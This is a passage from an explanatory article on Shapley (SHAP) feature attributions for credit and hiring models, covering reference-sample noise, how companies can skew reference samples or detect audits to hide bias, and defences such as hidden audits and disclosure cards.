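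Some users avoid the variation by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which references the software draws. The same applicant then always gets the same explanation, but it is no more accurate. Suppose the lender in the earlier loan example, whose score subtracts 3 points for each percentage point of utilisation, always uses the same 100 approved applicants as references. If they average 33% utilisation and all approved applicants average 30%, every rejected applicant's attribution for utilisation will be 9 points too high. Rerunning the software would not reveal the error, though an interval would show that an error of this size was possible.

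### Choosing a small sample carefully

Using thousands of references can take too long. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the researchers needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once with 100 references each. If the time grows in proportion to the number of references, 1,600 references would take 16 days. It would therefore help if 100 well-chosen references could replace a much larger random sample.

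One option is to sort the references by the model's prediction, divide them into five equal groups and draw 20 from each. This makes the average prediction, and so the total of the attributions, more stable. It stabilizes the attributions of individual features less, because references with the same prediction can produce quite different attributions, as the two groups at 0.67 in the income example did.

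In 2025, Baniecki and colleagues proposed compress then explain (CTE), which picks a small set of real cases that together resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compared CTE with random sampling, using 100 references for each method and the same neural network as before.

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with a different top feature: random | Pairs of runs with a different top feature: CTE |
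|---|---|---|
| German credit | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% |

CTE helped where random sampling performed worst, but it still left the main reason uncertain in nearly a third of the comparisons. It did slightly worse on the two small datasets. These tests come from a single study by researchers who did not develop the method, and they measure rankings, while CTE aims to reduce the error in the attributions themselves. A lender using CTE would need to compress only the group it chose, such as approved applicants, because compressing the whole dataset would bring back the rejected ones.

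K-means can also shorten the list of references. It clusters the cases by their features, and the software uses the centre of each cluster in place of its members. In the study, the k-means explanations hardly changed from run to run, but they could differ greatly from explanations that used the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 16% with CTE and 6% with random sampling.

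This difference arises because a cluster centre, like the mean vector, may match no real person and can give different attributions from the cases it summarises.

### Noise or a change of question

Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore differ because of chance or because they use different reference groups. Taking larger samples is the most direct way to tell which. As the samples grow, the difference due to chance shrinks, leaving only the difference due to the reference groups.

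In the bike example, the −10 for hour with 100 references and the +3 with the full test set are two estimates of the same quantity, and the first interval easily includes the second estimate. In the Lending Club example, the attribution for credit score rose by 0.02 when the references changed from all applications to only accepted ones. That is almost 30 times the widest interval in either case, ±0.0007, so sampling can't explain the change. The lender has to decide which comparison it wants, and more data won't help with that.

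Retraining the model can also change an explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations than redrawing the references on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. Retraining keeps the question the same but applies it to a different model, which may weigh the applicant's features differently even if it reaches the same decision, so this disagreement is not sampling noise.

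*RelShap* claims that the choice between the training data and the full dataset has a negligible effect. These results are consistent with that claim, which doesn't cover how many references to draw. In RelShap's own experiments, the reference sample was the entire training set for seven of the nine datasets, so they could show little of the noise that comes from drawing references. Two samples from the same distribution give the same attributions if both are large enough, but at 100 references they often rank the features differently.

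An interval measures only sampling uncertainty. The misleading value of −0.79 for capital gains under uniform sampling had an interval no wider than about ±0.01, and drawing more of the same references would have made it narrower.

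## Detecting and disclosing a misleading reference

Suppose an employer's model outputs 1 ("hire") for every man and 0 ("reject") for every woman, whatever else their applications contain. A rejected woman asks why, and the employer compares her with other women who applied. Every hybrid input then describes a woman, so every output is 0 and every feature, including sex, gets an attribution of zero. If the employer instead compares her with the people it hired, who are all men, switching to her sex changes the output from 1 to 0, whatever order the features are switched in. Sex then gets an attribution of −1 and every other feature gets zero.

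With this model, the attribution for sex is always minus the share of men among the references.

| References | Share of men | Attribution for sex | All other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other women | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| People in her occupation, most of them women | 5% | −0.05 | 0 |
| All applicants | 50% | −0.50 | 0 |
| People the employer hired | 100% | −1 | 0 |

The calculation is correct in every row. The second row shows that an employer can nearly hide the rule by matching on something correlated with sex instead of on sex itself.

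An explanation of all zeros would look odd, but a model that is stricter with women without excluding them is harder to catch. In the audition example, comparing the woman with other women who got a "maybe" attributed the whole −1 to height, which looks like an ordinary reason.

Matching holds a characteristic constant, so a matched explanation provides no evidence about how the model treats that characteristic. Matching is still legitimate when the question takes the characteristic as given and nobody presents the answer as proof of fairness. The older man in the mortality study learns more from a comparison with men of a similar age, and a loan applicant who wants to know what she can change doesn't need to hear about her age. The explanation should list the matched characteristics, and somebody should test separately how the model uses them. For the hiring model, it's enough to change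 the sex on the woman's record and rerun the model. This test needs no references, and it changes the output from 0 to 1.

That test fails if the model discriminates indirectly. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, illustrate this with two models that make the same decisions and produce the same gap between two groups. One uses the sensitive feature, which gets an attribution of −1, while the other uses a correlated feature, so the sensitive feature gets zero. An auditor therefore also needs the raw hiring rates for men and women.

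### A skewed sample that passes the tests

The same paper mainly studies a company that chooses the references for its own audit. The auditor has the model's predictions for everyone in two groups, such as men and women, and sees that women do worse. The company replies that legitimate features, such as strength in a job that involves heavy lifting, explain the gap. To check this, the auditor compares women with men one pair at a time and averages the attributions. By the sum rule, the averaged attributions add up to the gap between the two groups' average predictions. A large share for sex would mean that the model uses sex directly. The company cites privacy and hands over only a sample from each group. It draws the women at random but picks men who will make sex look unimportant.

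Laberge and colleagues tried this 46 times, with samples of 200 people, on models trained on four public datasets. The median cut in the sensitive feature's attribution was about 90% for race in the COMPAS reoffending data and for age in a bank's marketing data. It was about 50% for gender in census income data and for the racial make-up of communities in crime data, although the most successful attack on each of these two also reached 90%.

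The auditor in these experiments tested whether the predictions for the sampled people looked like a random draw from the predictions for their whole group. The tests wrongly flagged no more than 5% of honest samples, as designed, but they consistently missed the manipulation. They compared only predictions, and very different people can have the same prediction.

In an invented example, a hiring model gives every man a score of 80. It gives women 80 if they have a degree and 40 if they don't. The rejected applicant is a woman without a degree.

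| Men used as references | Their scores | Sex | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without degrees | All 80 | −40 | 0 |
| Men with degrees | All 80 | −20 | −20 |
| Half with and half without, as in the full group | All 80 | −30 | −10 |

A company can shrink the attribution for sex from −30 to −20 by supplying only men with degrees as the reference. A test of the scores can't reveal this selection, because every man scores 80. An auditor who knew that half of the men had no degree would notice it at once, but in the paper's scenario the company keeps that information private.

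The manipulation has limits. It leaves the model and the gap between the groups unchanged, so the auditor still sees that women do worse and is misled only about the reason. The published version applies to RBShap and targets one sensitive feature at a time, although Laberge and colleagues have preliminary results for several. It would fail on an additive scorecard, because comparing a woman with any man gives sex the same attribution, the difference between the points assigned for being a woman and for being a man.

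Laberge and colleagues advise auditors to be sceptical even when they can reproduce a company's attributions. Rerunning the software on the company's sample checks the arithmetic but not the choice of sample.

### Hiding the audit from the company

A company can also cheat by changing the model's answers. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, ranks the vulnerability of explanations to deliberate manipulation among the most significant findings in its field. It describes a 2020 attack by Slack and others, in which a biased model detects an auditor's queries because they don't look like its training data, and passes them to a harmless model, which SHAP then explains instead. Better references wouldn't solve this, because the biased model can detect the audit from the hybrid inputs SHAP creates.

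Companies sometimes react to audits they can see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what turned up.

Godinot and colleagues propose an audit that conceals which cases the auditor is checking:

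1. The auditor and the company agree on a set of cases several times larger than the audit needs.
2. The company records the model's answer for every case and commits to those answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor looks up the answers for a random sample. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval prevents the company from seeing which answers the auditor looked up.
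4. The sample includes a few cases whose answers the auditor already knows, for example from using the company's public service. If one of those answers is different, the company has been caught.

Without this protection, cheating takes little effort. If an audit covers 200 men and 200 women, a company can hide one percentage point of a gap in approval rates by changing two answers, and ten points by changing 20. Suppose the auditor knows the answers to five cases, and each has an 80% chance of escaping the company's notice. By the paper's formulas, the auditor then has an 18% chance of catching the 20 changes. If the 400 cases come from an agreed set of 2,000, the company would change about 310 answers to be 95% sure of passing, and the auditor's chance rises to 48%. The improvement could be smaller, because fewer than 310 changes might also be enough.

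In calculations with three real datasets, the hidden audit often doubled the chance of detection, but it did little for small groups. Where the smallest group made up 8% of cases, the auditor would rarely catch the company even with 50 known answers.

The paper's results are for gaps in approval rates. Shapley explanations would be harder to audit in this way, because the auditor also needs predictions for hybrids, and with ten features each pair of people can produce about a thousand of them. But a simpler use of the same idea would deal with the skewed samples. The company fixes a numbered list of all its cases, the auditor picks row numbers at random, and the company hands over only those rows. The company shares no more data than before and no longer chooses the references. The auditor can also check the rows against the predictions the company supplied earlier.

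Godinot and colleagues review three other kinds of defence. Auditors can compare a company's answers with what they already know about the correct answers, provided the company doesn't know exactly what the auditors know. Cryptographic proofs can show that a model has some property without revealing the model, but they typically need the company's cooperation and may need a lot of computing power. Secure hardware can guarantee which program produced the answers, as long as everyone trusts the manufacturer.

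### Checks that need no cryptography

An auditor should start by finding out who drew the references, from what list, and whether they had already seen the resulting explanations. If the company drew them, the auditor should repeat the calculation with their own sample from the full list. A written rule, such as "everyone who scored at the cutoff in the past year", is easier to verify than a file of selected cases.

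Someone who has only the explanation can easily check the references' mean prediction. By the sum rule, it equals the explained prediction minus the sum of the attributions. The rejected loan applicant in the earlier example scored 0, and his attributions against all applicants were +20, +15 and −5, which add up to 30. The references therefore scored −30 on average. The cutoff is 60, so any claim that the lender compared him with approved applicants would be false. The applicant can't do this check with a letter that lists only the top two reasons, because it needs every attribution.

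The auditor also needs to know how many of the references belong to each protected group. If all of them share the person's sex, the auditor can learn nothing from a zero attribution for sex, and if only a few differ, the attribution may be misleadingly small. The references' other features matter too, as the men with degrees show. An auditor who compares these features one column at a time can miss unusual combinations, so it is better for the auditor to draw references at random than to compare averages.

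Rerunning the explanation with a second reference shows how much a conclusion depends on the first. To check for a suspected rule about sex, the most revealing reference is people of the other sex who got the outcome the applicant wanted. In the men-only hiring example, using this reference changes the attribution for sex from 0 to −1. If the main reason or the sign of an attribution changes, and larger samples don't remove the difference, the audit report should include both results.

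The auditor can also repeat the calculation without impossible hybrids. *RelShap* gives the example of a rejected 35-year-old loan applicant in a dataset that records both age and life stage. SHAP gave life stage the largest attribution, +0.23, but its hybrids included 35-year-olds in the "older" life stage. When the calculation kept the two features consistent, life stage's attribution fell to zero and age became the top feature. Both calculations were exact, so the change did not come from sampling error.

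### A filled-in Shapley Card

Pliatsika proposes that every Shapley explanation should come with a Shapley Card, a short form that records the choices behind it. The idea follows model cards, which developers use to document what a model is for and how it performs. This is how the lender might fill in the card for its rejected applicant, using people at the cutoff as references:

| Field | Meaning | Entry |
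|---|---|---|
| Intended context | Why the explanation exists | To give a rejected applicant the main reasons |
| Explicand | The person being explained | Income $60,000, utilisation 50%, 6 account years |
| Model | How the lender produces the outcome | 2 × income − 3 × utilisation + 5 × account years |
| Target | The output being explained | The score, which was 0 |
| Reference | The comparison group | All 400 applicants who scored exactly 60, the cutoff, in the past year |
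| Attributes | The features that share the credit | Income, utilisation and account years, each on its own |
| Assumptions | How the calculation fills in missing values | From one reference applicant at a time (RBShap) |
| Other | Any approximation, and its error | None, since the calculation uses all 400 |

Pliatsika's own sample cards are much shorter. For the audition example, the reference field contains only "Population" on one card and "'Maybe' units" on the other. An outsider couldn't carry out the checks above with that information, so the lender should add four lines:

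| Extra field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who chose the references | The credit policy team, by a written rule, before scoring any of this year's applicants |
| Mean score of the references | 60 |
| Make-up by protected group | 18% are under 30, compared with 24% of all applicants |
| Result with a second reference | Against all approved applicants, utilisation replaces income as the main reason |

The date of the choice matters because the card has no field for references that the lender tried and dropped. Choosing the rule in advance stops the lender from searching for the most convenient group. Pliatsika calls for research on which combinations of choices are hardest to manipulate.

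The applicant doesn't need the card. For him, the lender could put the main points in one sentence:

> We compared your application with the 400 from the past year that scored exactly our pass mark. Yours scored lower mainly because your income was $60,000 (their average was $74,000) and you were using 50% of your available credit (their average was 42%).

This notice goes beyond what Regulation B requires, but it's still a poor guide to getting approved. If the applicant matched both averages, he would score 52, 8 points short of approval. The lender could add that it would have approved him if he had been using 30% of his credit and nothing else had changed.

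Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist in which researchers who use feature attributions in a paper state the mathematical choices behind their results. They group these choices into five kinds. The two that matter most for Shapley explanations are the payoff rule, which defines what it means for a feature to be missing, and the reference, which they sum up as "Compared to what?" The other three belong mainly to other methods, such as Integrated Gradients. The checklist helps other researchers repeat a calculation, while Pliatsika's card also records why somebody wanted the explanation. Pliatsika describes the card as a starting point and wants versions for readers with different levels of technical knowledge.

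### One reference for everyone, or one for each question

Much of this disclosure would be unnecessary if everybody used the same reference. As described earlier, Pliatsika objects that a fixed reference also fixes the question the explanation answers. But a standard reference has an advantage in a dispute between a company and an auditor, because the company can't choose it.

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes a candidate for the standard. The method selects a fixed number of real cases whose predictions are closest to the model's average prediction over the data, then shifts the selection slightly until its mean matches that average. The attributions then add up to the difference between the explained prediction and the average prediction, as they do when the whole dataset is the reference. However, the whole dataset also includes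 cases with predictions far above and far below the average, which can cancel one another. The selection isn't random, so anyone with the same model and data gets the same references. Hentschel suggests reporting how many cases the method kept and their average prediction, because a model may have few cases near its average.

On the men-only hiring model, such a standard would expose the discrimination. If half of the applicants are men, the average output is 0.5, and only a reference group that is half men can match it. Sex would then get an attribution of −0.5 for every rejected woman, and the employer couldn't change that to zero by comparing her only with other women. The employer could still supply a skewed dataset, so the auditor would have to check it against the full list of applicants.

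In the loan example, the average applicant scores −30, well below the cutoff, so Hentschel's references would all be applicants whom the lender rejected. An applicant who scored 0 would learn why he scored higher than they did, but he had asked why he didn't get the loan.

Pliatsika argues for choosing the reference to fit the question, because Shapley's theorem leaves the choice of payoffs open and different payoffs answer different questions. One demonstration, using a model that recognises handwritten digits, explains the same three images of 1s and 7s against two reference sets. With other 1s and 7s as the reference, the attributions highlighted only the pixels typical of those digits, while with 5s and 8s they also highlighted areas such as the lower-left curve of an 8. Both results are useful, and no single reference set could produce both.

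Pliatsika argues that causal knowledge would settle how the features affect one another, but somebody would still have to choose the comparison group and the output to explain. This is a reply to researchers who blame the disagreement on missing causal knowledge and hold that a complete causal model of the data would leave one correct Shapley value. Pliatsika seems right, because even with a perfect account of how income affects debt, a lender has to decide whether to compare an applicant with everyone or with the people it approved.

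Hentschel accepts much of this. The paper argues that the question should determine the reference, and it presents the average prediction as the standard for only one question, namely why the model's output differs from its usual output. The same method can use a decision threshold instead. For the lender, the reference would then be applicants with scores close to 60, much like the barely approved group but including some who just missed the cutoff. A regulator could therefore set one rule for rejection letters and another for audits. Companies could no longer pick a convenient reference, and applicants would still get an answer to the question they asked. Someone with an unusual question would need a different reference, and the standard result could be reported alongside theirs.

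### How people respond to the explanations

Disclosure helps only if readers use it well, and the evidence on that is discouraging. None of the Shapley variants that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested reliably improved people's decisions. One variant, the closest to comparing a rejected applicant with approved ones, drew its references only from cases with a particular model output. Participants found it confusing, and the odds that they rated one of its explanations as clear were about 0.68 times the average for all the variants.

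The same variant did very well on several measures that researchers calculate without human participants. It concentrated the credit on the fewest features, and putting its top features back into a blank case restored the model's confidence faster than with any other variant. Its weakness was stability, as small changes to a case altered its explanations more than those of the other variants. A developer who relied on these measures might well have chosen it for the review screen. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such measures to debug explanations, and testing explanations on people before assuming they help.

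For the variant with filtered references, the odds of a correct decision were 0.79 times those with no explanation, with a standard error of 0.15, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The model's own score mattered much more. The further off it was, the more often people decided wrongly, whichever explanation they saw.

The study was blinded, so participants weren't supposed to know which variant they were seeing. Someone who sees that income counted against an applicant, without knowing that the comparison is with approved applicants, has good reason to be confused. Stating the comparison on the screen might have helped, but the study didn't test that. It also took place under controlled conditions, so it doesn't show whether people learn to read these explanations with practice. Before relying on a notice like the one above, a lender should show it to some applicants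 and ask whom they think they were compared with.
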